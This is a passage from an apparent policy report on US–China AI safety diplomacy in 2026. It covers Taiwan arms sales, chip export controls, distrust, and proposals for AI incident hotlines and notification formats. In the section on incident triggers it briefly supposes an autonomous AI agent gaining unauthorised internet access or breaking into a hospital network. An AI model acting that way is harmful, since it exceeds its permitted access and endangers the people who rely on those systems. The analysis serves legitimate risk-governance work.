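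Arthur Zhin-Sheng Wang of Taiwan's Central Police University went further the same day. In a second Liberty Times report, he argued that Trump had kept within the Six Assurances because he had listened to Xi without replying and had spoken about arms only once he was on his plane. This is hard to accept, because Trump himself says he discussed arms sales with Xi in great detail. Wang is more convincing when he says that Trump's refusal to tell Xi whether American troops would defend Taiwan helps to deter an attack.

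In September the MAC took a harder tone towards Beijing. Yam News reported that the council said on the 25th that Beijing was trying to connect Taiwan with the new "strategic stability" between the United States and China, and that such stability was no pretext for annexing the island. Two days later Shen said that the rivalry between the United States and China, American policy on Taiwan, and international support for peace in the strait had not changed. He cited the US ambassador in Beijing, David Perdue, who had said that Trump fully supported the Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances, and that the war with Iran would not affect policy on Taiwan. Shen thought Xi had probably wanted to trade help on Iran for concessions on Taiwan and that Trump had refused. UDN reported this as the council's assessment, and neither president had said it.

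Liang was more cautious on 2 October. He said the summit had achieved little, but Beijing was using it to suggest that Washington was unwilling or unable to intervene in the strait. Beijing might take more risks, he said, if it overestimated its own strength (Yam News). Hours before China published its account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Taipei said that Taiwan was not the focus of the meeting, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi did raise Taiwan.

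Lai's officials would probably have sounded confident whatever happened in the meetings, because they depend on Trump and would gain nothing by accusing him of betrayal. The Kuomintang (KMT) has the opposite incentive, since doubts about Washington strengthen its case for engaging Beijing. After the September summit, the KMT accused the government of ignoring a diplomatic warning, and Lu Shiow-yen, the party's mayor of Taichung, urged the government to watch for messages passed "under the table". Huang Kwei-bo, a diplomacy professor at National Chengchi University, told UDN that Taiwan used to call itself a chess player and was now a spectator. But he did not expect Trump to change the substance of the one-China policy, because Beijing would have to concede a great deal to get that.

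### Taiwanese views of the AI dialogue

Taiwanese commentators have written much less about the AI dialogue than about the weapons, and several doubt it will achieve anything. Tan Yao-nan of the Cross-Strait Policy Association said three days before the Washington summit that the subject was already "settled". He expected a framework for communication but no firm agreement (Newtalk). The economist Lien Hsien-ming found the idea of real cooperation baffling. He wrote that Trump insists on leading in AI and China wants to go its own way, and asked which of them would agree to slow down (UDN).

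Others welcome the dialogue. An op-ed in UDN on 27 September, *中美新格局 我應認清風險* ("We must recognise the risks in the new US–China pattern"), took the dialogue and the incident channel as evidence that both powers now accept that such a dangerous technology needs guardrails as well as competition. The writer saw the two countries settling into a long series of negotiations that would help them avoid miscalculation. The summit had kept Taiwan off the list of subjects the two powers could coordinate on, but the writer feared that once they manage their whole relationship together, either might link Taiwan to a subject that is on it. The writer wanted Taiwan to improve relations with Beijing and not tie itself entirely to one side.

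A more enthusiastic piece two days earlier, *中美AI競合 台可成樞紐* ("Taiwan can be a hub as the US and China compete and cooperate on AI"), proposed that Taiwan become a supplier that both powers had an interest in protecting. It also recommended closer links with the mainland's AI industry, which Washington would be unlikely to welcome. It mentions that China's commerce ministry had confirmed a first AI dialogue between Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, held under the trade talks. The White House was probably counting from this dialogue when it promised a "next" one by November.

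On 13 May, before either government had announced an AI safety dialogue, Liao Ming-hui considered what one could mean for Taiwan in *從黃仁勳登上空軍一號 看台灣與美中AI競合*, a column prompted by the Nvidia chief executive's trip to Beijing on Air Force One. Liao, a former factory manager who writes in the pro-independence Liberty Times, thought Taiwan might benefit in the short term from lower risk. But he thought it would have to accept the two powers' rules if they treated it as a bargaining chip in the supply chain and gave it no say. He wanted Taiwan to develop its own ability to verify models, audit data and share warnings of AI threats between industries, so that it would have something to contribute.

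These writers disagree about Beijing, but they all worry about what else American and Chinese officials might settle in talks on runaway AI. None of them objects to the two sides discussing runaway AI itself.

### Three possible trades

The easiest concession for Trump to make to Xi would be a change of wording, saying that Washington "opposes" Taiwan's independence. Before the September summit, Chang Teng-chi, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, described how this might happen. In Chang's view, Beijing wanted a fourth communiqué but was unlikely to get one, so it might settle for a joint statement that combined AI safety, the trade truce and some language on Taiwan. The two governments instead published separate lists of results, neither of which mentioned Taiwan.

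In Shenzhen, even the Chinese account reported Trump using the usual "does not support" wording on Taiwanese independence. Beijing would have had strong reason to publicise a change. A private promise, like Nixon's in 1972, would not appear in any readout, but it would be worth less to Xi now, because much of the value of "oppose" comes from Taiwanese people hearing it. On the available evidence, Trump has not made this trade. He came closest in May, when he said he was not looking to have anybody "go independent".

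Taipei has more reason to fear for the weapons, because Trump said the decision depended on China. The package has been delayed, and the readouts show no Chinese commitment in return. Lien suggested that Trump was holding back because Xi cared so much about Taiwan, which would give Trump something to bargain with later. If so, the package gives Trump leverage only while Beijing believes he might approve it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, by Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk, warns that China sees the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of sales, and that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. They add that the delay also deepens a political fight in Taiwan over defence spending.

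Still, Glaser and Munk count three earlier disruptions, in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015, the last much longer than the present one. Defence Minister Wellington Koo said in late September that existing sales were unchanged (Associated Press, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*, 2026). Taiwan received five long-delayed F-16V fighters in October and November, part of a backlog of almost $30 billion. Trump has so far conceded only a delay in the new package. Some analysts in Taipei expected him to approve it in batches from the end of the year, while those quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) expected him to wait until he had finished meeting Xi. Koo said in October that he had not heard of any plan to split the package (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it has not heard new US arms sales will be*, 2026). Glaser and Munk recommend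 starting with a small portion.

The third trade would concern chips and computing power. It is the most closely connected with AI, but Taiwanese officials discuss it least. Liao thought that Taiwanese companies would face more complicated compliance if Washington relaxed its controls in return for Chinese promises, and that Taiwan would face more economic and military pressure from China if Washington tightened them. Some Taiwanese firms might welcome looser controls, which would bring more Chinese orders.

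Nothing published about the AI dialogue commits Washington to any limit on chips or computing power, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. Those controls already bind TSMC, and China had no part in making them. A January op-ed in UDN, *矽盛世秩序 台應保持彈性* ("Taiwan should stay flexible in the Pax Silica order"), complained that American-led rules on exports and investment were leaving Taiwan less free to set its own policy. Taipei has good reason to fear chip rules made without it, but until now Washington alone has made them.

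### Trust in the United States

Many Taiwanese distrusted Washington before Trump returned to office. In a September 2023 telephone survey of 1,211 people by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, 34% considered the United States trustworthy, down from about 45% in 2021. Over the past five years, a government-funded defence institute has also polled people on whether the United States would send soldiers if China invaded. Associated Press' *Taiwan may take backseat when Xi, Trump meet for third time* (2026) reports that respondents are split about evenly and describes attitudes as roughly steady.

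The "negotiating chip" remark may have done harm despite that steadiness. A person can believe that American troops would come in a war and also that a president would delay missiles to sell soybeans. Glaser told the Wall Street Journal in May that Taiwan's morale and its confidence in Washington would suffer seriously if Washington announced no arms sales in the coming months (republished in Hindustan Times as *Taiwan presses its case after Trump puts arms sales in question*). Washington announced none. Her prediction could be tested fairly by asking similar samples the same question about trust before and after May 2026.

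### What Congress and the law can stop

Congress supports arms sales to Taiwan. Its members informally cleared the $14 billion package in January, and a bipartisan group of senators wrote to Trump before the Beijing summit that support for Taiwan "is not up for negotiation". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, praised Lai's statement of 17 May. But Congress can block a sale more easily than it can force one, and the Taiwan Relations Act sets no deadline for supplying arms. Lawmakers can embarrass Trump, hold up his nominees or attach conditions to his budget, and any of these might make a long delay politically harder for him.

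Members of Congress have less control over what a president says. When Carter ended the defence treaty with Taipei, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members sued him, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in December 1979. Congress had by then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which repaired much of the damage but did not reverse the decision. Lawmakers could now write the Six Assurances into law, but Trump would have to sign the bill or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

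Neither the act nor the assurances mention chips. Many of Taiwan's strongest supporters in Congress also want the strictest controls on China, so they would probably fight an AI deal that loosened those controls. They would have much less reason to object to a deal that placed new duties on TSMC.

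## Whether Taiwan or technology controls blocks the talks more

Between 2022 and 2026, Chinese officials regularly complained about American arms for Taiwan and American controls on chips. Either could explain why the two governments have talked so little about AI. Beijing has announced that it was suspending other talks because of Taiwan. It has announced no suspensions because of chip controls, but it spent much of the one full meeting on AI, in Geneva, arguing about them.

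### Six episodes

| Episode | Shock | Reason Beijing gave for its protest | Talks on AI | Talks on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taipei | Breach of the one-China principle | None existed | Beijing cancels three sets of military meetings and suspends five other areas, including climate |
| October 2022 | First broad US controls on AI chips | Abuse of export controls | None existed | No new halt; Biden and Xi meet five weeks later and reopen climate talks |
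| May 2024 | Washington withdraws some Huawei chip licences and raises tariffs; Lai Ching-te is about to take office | American restrictions on Chinese AI | The Geneva round goes ahead; no second round follows | Climate talks go ahead the week before |
| July 2024 | US arms sales to Taiwan | Arms sales and other harm to China's core interests | Beijing does not mention them; still no second round | Beijing suspends nuclear arms control talks; military meetings continue |
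| December 2025 | $11 billion arms package for Taiwan | Arms sales | None under way | Beijing sanctions companies and holds drills, but keeps planning for Trump's visit |
| November 2026 | US rule against renting advanced chips abroad | "Economic coercion", contrary to the two sides' understandings | By early December neither government has announced a halt or a new round | The Shenzhen summit and farm trade talks go ahead |

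Both suspensions in the table followed American dealings with Taiwan. Beijing also halted military or arms control talks over the island in 1995, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2011. It has sometimes broken off contact for other reasons, such as US sanctions on its weapons purchases in 2018 and the balloon incident in 2023, but not over a chip rule.

The chip controls of October 2022 are a weak test of whether technology controls block talks, because two months earlier Beijing had already cut most of the contacts it usually cuts. The tightening of 17 October 2023 is a better test, because climate talks had resumed by then and Beijing had other meetings it could cancel. Instead, it sent arms control officials to Washington twenty days later, and nine days after that Xi agreed to start talks on AI.

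Beijing may protest technology controls and arms sales to Taiwan in different ways. It has answered American technology controls and tariffs with its own export controls on metals, which hurt American companies. It has no comparable reply to an arms sale. It can sanction the weapons makers, but they do little business in China, so it cancels meetings instead. Beijing also hopes to use the AI talks to get more chips, so halting them over chips would make little sense. The number of suspensions is therefore a poor measure of how much each grievance holds up the talks.

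### The case for Taiwan

Beijing reportedly threatened to cancel Xi's September 2026 summit visit if Washington approved new arms for Taiwan before it. The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026) carries the 12 September report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, which cites several unnamed people familiar with the US–China relationship. Beijing had not yet announced the visit, so it could have cancelled without much embarrassment. The AI incident channel came out of that summit and might not have been set up if Beijing had cancelled.

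No comparable threat over chips is publicly known. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists" but also asked to settle the matter by consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi then hosted Trump on schedule. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he linked the danger of "major disruptions" only to Taiwan.

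Taken together, two other Chinese statements link the AI dialogue to Taiwan through the idea of strategic stability. On 28 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called government talks on AI "integral" to a relationship of strategic stability, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported. In November Wu Xinbo, who heads Fudan University's Institute of International Studies, said that American handling of Taiwan bore directly on strategic stability (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Neither man said that an arms sale could end the AI dialogue, but Beijing could reach that conclusion without adopting a new doctrine.

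Some Americans, including Lyle Goldstein, also rank Taiwan first. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in November 2026 that export controls upset Chinese leaders "practically more than anything else right now other than maybe Taiwan". He was explaining how bad the new chip rule was for Beijing (*US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, Business Times, 2026).

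Two events weaken the case that Taiwan is the bigger obstacle. In May 2024, Beijing sent officials to the AI talks in Geneva just before Lai's inauguration. In December 2025, it announced no cancellation of talks over a record US arms package for Taiwan.

### The case for chip controls

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, makes the fullest American argument against the controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He traces them to "compute governance", the idea that governments can manage the dangers of AI by restricting the hardware it needs. People working on AI safety were at first concerned about misuse in general. He writes that the focus narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022, and that officials came to believe the first country to build human-level AI would gain a decisive advantage. That belief encourages secrecy and speed. Guardrails that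 the whole world accepts require Beijing's participation, and Triolo thinks American policy has shut Beijing out of the work of establishing them.

Triolo also thinks the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to human-level AI, using processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan, they might act against the island when they otherwise would not. Taiwan and the controls would then be hard to separate as barriers to the talks, because a policy meant to slow Chinese AI would have increased the risk of war.

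Triolo's prediction that American policy would keep blocking progress looks too strong for the bilateral talks, since Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue with the technology controls still in force. It has held up better for international rules, which he was writing about. Triolo is a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group and counts chip companies' losses among the costs of the controls.

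Several Chinese commentators share this view. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published on the day Trump landed in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University complained that Washington increasingly justified export controls, investment limits and technology alliances on national security grounds (Xiao, 2026). Xiao argued that treating China only as a rival in AI "risks narrowing the space for practical cooperation on shared risks". He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times after the Shenzhen summit that Washington should take concrete steps to undo the damage from the November rule. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, has warned that safety talks could themselves become a way to contain China.

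The November rule could also cut off a substantial share of China's advanced computing power, because it targets both data centres rented abroad and smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of that power from the rented data centres and another 7% from the smuggled chips. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* mentions reports that the restrictions have already slowed some Chinese models.

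Washington has its own complaints about technology. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) lists smuggling, rented chips and distillation ahead of catastrophic risk. Distillation means training a smaller model to copy the behaviour of a larger one. The US government accuses about half a dozen Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and Beijing calls the accusation unfounded. To settle the dispute, officials would have to agree on what counts as improper copying and how to gather evidence of it, which could take several meetings before they discussed accidents or loss of control.

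Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department and the National Security Council also directed and wrote the chip rule that the Commerce Department issued. Chinese negotiators would therefore discuss shared dangers with the department that had just tried to cut off their companies' computing power, but they would also be talking to someone who could restore it. Bessent treats the two subjects as separate. He said of the leaders' understanding on military AI that "there's nothing to do with competition" in it (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

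If the two governments dropped the AI meeting due in November because of the new chip rule, it would be the first known case of chip controls stopping AI talks. But nobody on either side has said the rule was the reason, and the governments may just not have agreed on an agenda.

### The case for distrust

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, would probably object to an agreement even if Washington lifted every chip control and Beijing dropped its claim to Taiwan. In September 2026 he told Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI. He said Washington could not check Chinese promises on AI as it had checked Soviet ones on missiles: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

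Xiao also sees distrust as central, calling it the "core constraint" in *Beyond the AI Race* and explaining how it reinforces itself. Politicians who think of AI as a race cannot propose cooperation without seeming to give up an advantage, so the officials who might build trust seldom meet. Meanwhile, each side becomes more likely to mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. Sacks sees this distrust as a reason not to make a deal, but Xiao sees it as a reason to begin with small steps that need little trust, such as comparing safety tests or practising for an accident together.

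The view of Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is closer to Sacks's. VOA reported that he told a panel the modest results of the September summit might already be near the most the relationship could accommodate.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger itself. According to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in the New York Times that Chinese leaders do not see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. American companies use AI to build better AI and worry about losing control of the process, while Chinese companies are short of computing power and think that risk is far away. Chan argued that Beijing is more afraid that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party.

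Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, disagrees in part. She said that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem (Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). She was discussing a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, that laboratories slow down. Beijing's recent behaviour supports her at least on misuse, because it has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. Chan's account may still be right about runaway AI.

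There is doubt in Washington too. Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". A Chinese official who read that, or heard Trump reject strong regulation, might reasonably conclude that American interest in AI safety was shallow.

Distrust explains the talks' limited results better than it explains their timing. It was high throughout these years, yet officials met in 2024, stopped, and agreed to resume in 2026. Distrust is also partly tied to the disputes over Taiwan and technology controls. If Chan is right that Chinese companies think runaway AI is remote because they lack computing power, American chip controls contributed to that belief. Arms sales to Taiwan also add to the distrust. If both disputes ended, only the difficulty of checking what the other side's laboratories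 are doing would clearly remain.

### How much the two governments' documents agree

If the Chinese government doubted AI risk, its own rules should show little concern about it. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, read 44 American and Chinese documents in their original languages, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. They collected the documents in April 2024 and labelled each relevant passage, line by line, by the risk it described and the remedy it proposed. Two of the researchers then separately rated the countries' overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

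They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Both countries' documents, for instance, treat unreliable systems and a lack of openness towards users as problems. This is evidence against the idea that China is indifferent to AI's dangers in general. It is much weaker evidence that China worries about loss of control, because a government can require a chatbot to be reliable without believing that an AI system might escape its operators.

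The method has other limits. There were about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. The researchers reported no formal measure of how consistently different readers labelled the same passage. One of their main American sources was President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked after they finished the analysis. They left out international declarations to see what each government tells its own people. Because they were looking for common ground, their results cannot rank the obstacles, although their introduction names the American chip controls as the most notable attempt to control the resources AI development needs.

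### Why the record cannot settle it

Beijing had an AI dialogue to halt in only three of the six episodes (May 2024, July 2024 and November 2026), and it announced no halt in any of them. In August 2022, AI was too new a subject in diplomacy for there to be any talks worth cutting. In July 2024, the first round was over and nobody had scheduled another, so Washington would have lost nothing from a suspension. Because all three cases had the same result, they cannot show whether Taiwan or technology controls matter more.

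Even the number of meetings is uncertain. China's commerce ministry counts the conversation during September's trade consultations as the first AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), but in November Bloomberg still described the first dialogue as upcoming.

A stated reason may also be a pretext. Gregory Kulacki thought China suspended the nuclear talks out of disappointment with them as well as over arms sales. With chips, the real reason could go unstated. A Chinese official who resented the November rule but wanted to protect the trade truce could let the AI talks stall without explanation, and outsiders would blame slow scheduling.

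The table does not include threats that succeed. If Kyodo's sources were right, Beijing threatened in September to cancel a summit over arms for Taiwan. Trump approved no arms, and the summit went ahead. He may have had other reasons to wait, but if the threat worked, Taiwan was constraining the relationship even though Beijing suspended nothing that month. The calm of 2026 therefore can't show that Taiwan had stopped mattering, because Trump withheld the $14 billion arms package throughout. Washington did tighten chip controls that year, so we can see how Beijing responded to tighter controls but not how it would have responded to approval of the package.

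Xi also has "a high incentive" to keep relations stable until the Communist Party congress in October 2027, according to Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. In The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026), she gave this as a reason she did not expect new American tariffs to derail relations. Washington had just proposed a 20% rate for China and warned that it could double. If Beijing would tolerate that, its patience over the chip rule may have more to do with the timing of the congress than with chips.

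Expert opinion is not much help either, because journalists ask about the news of the day. Roberts was commenting on a chip rule and Wu on a summit at which Xi had raised Taiwan. Taiwan seems more likely to cause a sudden, announced end to the AI talks, while chip controls and distrust seem more likely to leave officials with little to agree on. This judgement is based on how Beijing has behaved in other talks, since it has never suspended an AI dialogue.

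### What would tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would come if Trump approved the $14 billion package after officials had set a date for an AI meeting and while Washington was not changing its chip rules.

If Taiwan is the main barrier, Beijing would likely respond to US approval of the arms sale by calling off the meeting and naming the sale as the reason. If chip controls are the main barrier, the meeting would likely go ahead, and the two sides would return to their usual argument about hardware. The AI dialogue began within the trade consultations, which Beijing has usually protected, so stopping the AI talks while farm trade talks continued would suggest that Beijing saw little harm in losing them. Approving the sale in small batches would be a weaker test because Beijing might not react to the first batch.

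Washington could test whether chip controls are blocking the talks by easing the controls while keeping its Taiwan policy the same. Quick progress afterward on testing methods or incident reports would support Triolo and Xiao's complaints about American policy. If China got the chips and its officials still had nothing to say about loss of control, Chan's view would look stronger.

A serious AI accident in China would test whether distrust or doubt about the danger is the bigger obstacle to talks for Beijing. If doubt is the bigger obstacle, an accident should make Beijing want a working channel, regardless of disputes over chips or Taiwan. If distrust is, Beijing might hide the accident instead. Schaefer expects a response like this, judging by how China handled the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

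## How to build AI risk channels that survive a Taiwan crisis

Beijing has usually cut a channel when doing so was visible enough to count as a protest, did China little harm, and hurt the United States. To survive a Taiwan crisis, an AI channel must therefore be less conspicuous, more useful to China, or easier for Washington to replace.

These aims conflict. Beijing gains little by cutting a channel that few people know about, but an official who has to use it at night may find that nobody senior backs it. A second channel means Washington loses less if Beijing cuts the first, but it also means Beijing loses less by doing so.

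The two parts of the September 2026 agreement need different protection. The Super Intelligence Dialogue needs officials to meet, so either government can stop it by refusing to attend. The incident channel could work without meetings, as the US–Soviet hotline did. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, he took the precaution of keeping chip export controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

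### What an incident notice needs

The two governments first have to agree which events require a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, Washington would warn Beijing of the break-in under Triolo's trigger, but under Chan's it might wait until the hospital had lost its records.

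An early trigger would produce many notices about trivial break-ins, and each would reveal to the other side how well a laboratory controls its systems. The two sides could use both triggers, so that engineers exchange notices about break-ins and senior officials hear only about harm. They could add Melanie Sisson's rule as a third, higher level, so that leaders hear quickly about anything that involves nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

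In her *Foreign Policy* essay of August 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for a wider list that includes unexpected behaviour by the most advanced models and newly found weaknesses in AI systems. A warning about unexpected behaviour inside a laboratory, before anything had escaped, would give the other side the most time to prepare. It would also be the hardest to obtain, because a company would be telling a foreign rival what its newest model can do.

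Neither government can tell the other about AI risks it does not know about. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed such laws, but the federal bills have stalled. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadline for telling a regulator. A separate White House task force is working on ways to report breaches, but it has no regulatory powers.

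China's government, by contrast, can order companies to talk, but it divides oversight among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other agencies. Many of the people who best understand the models work in research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's systems. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and thinks both countries have it. An American official with a warning would need to know which Chinese agency to call, and that agency would need the power to make a company act.

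Triolo thought the job would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The US Commerce Department body that tests AI models has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Delo, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. A duty desk that answers at any hour would need several shifts of people who can read both computer logs and Chinese.

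Secrets are easier to protect in a warning than in a discussion of safety methods. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, write that participants in talks about advanced AI may spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or accidentally reveal what their own side can already do. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, suggest sharing how to run safety tests but not the results, and discussing filters and usage limits that sit outside a model but not its inner workings. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that many technologies for making AI safer also have other uses, so even under this approach it will sometimes be hard to decide what to share.

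In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a minimal message for reporting an incident. It would give the incident's time window, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who or what caused it, any signs of faked evidence, and the steps taken to stop it spreading. None of this requires a company to describe its model. Qi would limit the channel to finding out whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading" and leave questions of blame for later.

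The line would also need regular tests. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour to check the equipment. But Chinese officials left American calls unanswered in 2001 and 2023 even though the equipment worked, so a useful test would also require a named official to reply to a fictional incident report within a set time. If Beijing stopped replying to tests, Washington would learn of the problem before a real incident.

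### Fixed dates and quiet contacts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has designed a fuller system. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* gives the dialogue four jobs: defining incidents, exchanging information routinely, setting up notification procedures and reviewing incidents afterwards. IAPS concluded from earlier dialogues that Washington and Beijing can keep talking when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. It says one of its models was the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA).

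The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) has a mixed record as a model, since Beijing cancelled its meetings in 2022. When meetings are scheduled in advance, a government has to explain why it misses one. This helped to keep the US–Soviet naval reviews going in 1980, but publishing the date also lets a government cancel publicly. The two governments could agree on dates a year ahead and announce each meeting only after it had ended. Congress and the press would then know less about the talks, and an American president who wanted credit for them might not accept that.

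A narrow agenda also matters. Before the Geneva talks of May 2024, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without a few concrete, tractable issues the channel could become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances". Much of what followed fit that description. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former White House official for China, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. Each side had arrived with its own idea of the agenda.

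In a related explanation, Knight and Singer say that Washington sent technical experts while China sent diplomats more concerned with chip controls. They overlook the Chinese officials from the science and industry ministries, but their remedy is still sensible. They would bring in researchers who work close to the Chinese government but outside it, for example from Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Lab.

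Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and emergency contact points in the relevant agencies that could later grow into a crisis mechanism. Such contacts attract little attention. Beijing allowed a Pentagon health official to visit during its 1996 missile tests, and few people noticed. The Foreign Ministry would also have little to suspend if an engineer at China's internet regulator were emailing an American counterpart about a faulty AI agent.

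Technical contacts also take years to build. RAND compared cases in which the United States considered helping other nuclear powers prevent unauthorised use of their weapons. Earlier contact was an important reason why sharing worked with the Soviet Union. A lack of earlier contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it. If AI is similar, engineers who meet for the first time during a crisis will get little done.

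### Other hosts, other forums and a nuclear line

A third country can host a meeting when neither government wants to receive the other's officials. Manoj Harjani, in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (RSIS, 2024), points to Singapore's reputation as a trusted participant in several forums on AI. Knight and Singer suggest Britain, whose AI Security Institute has the technical staff to discuss risks with each power separately when the two are not speaking. But Britain is an American ally that shares intelligence with Washington, so Chinese officials might tell it less than they would tell Singapore, though Singapore has fewer specialists.

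A neutral host could be more useful as a relay than as a venue, since meeting on neutral ground did not keep the Geneva talks going past one round. If a notice from Washington went unanswered for an hour, the American desk could send the same text to Singapore's cyber agency and ask it to telephone Beijing. To stay silent, Beijing would then have to ignore two governments, including one with no part in the dispute. Singapore might not want the job, because each side could blame it for a late or garbled message.

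International bodies are a slower fallback. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, March 2026) suggests that countries might notify one another of AI risks through multilateral platforms. Beijing would find it awkward to leave a UN mechanism over an American arms sale to Taiwan, because it presents itself as the UN's defender on AI. But the UN's new AI bodies have no duty desk, Washington distrusts them, and Taiwan has no seat on them.

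Incidents involving nuclear weapons could use a separate line. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests building on the 2024 Lima statement by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt its principle, then extending it to other strategic weapons. He also wants experts to break nuclear scenarios into steps and identify where AI adds danger. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

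*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published by Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, proposes either a new AI hotline or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. It gives the example of an American drone that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm over the South China Sea, where the US military would want to tell the Chinese military that the drone's behaviour is unintended.

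The defence ministries' line is the obvious choice for an incident involving a military drone, because only the military can explain what its own drone did. Civilian incidents should probably go to the trade negotiators who now run the AI talks, because a hospital's warning should not depend on a line that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) may decline to answer.

### Talks outside government

Unofficial talks, known as Track 2, have outlasted most of the official ones. The longest-running on AI, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) runs the Chinese side, and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, leads the American side. In Brookings (2025), Kahl said the two sides meet in person in third countries. Some earlier meetings took place by video.

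The dialogue's working group on terminology met twice by video in August and September 2023, while Beijing was refusing official military meetings. The dialogue's sixth round took place by video on 7 April 2022, four months before Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, according to CISS (2022). The seventh took place between then and August 2023, but its exact date is unclear.

On 29 September 2023 more than 30 people gathered in Milan for the eighth round, CISS (2023) reported. Although the official military meetings were still suspended, Kahl, who had left the Pentagon that summer, gave a speech, and Zhu Qichao, a scholar at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, helped close the meeting. The dialogue therefore ran during the later part of the freeze. It is uncertain whether the dialogue met during the first months after Pelosi's visit, when Beijing was angriest.

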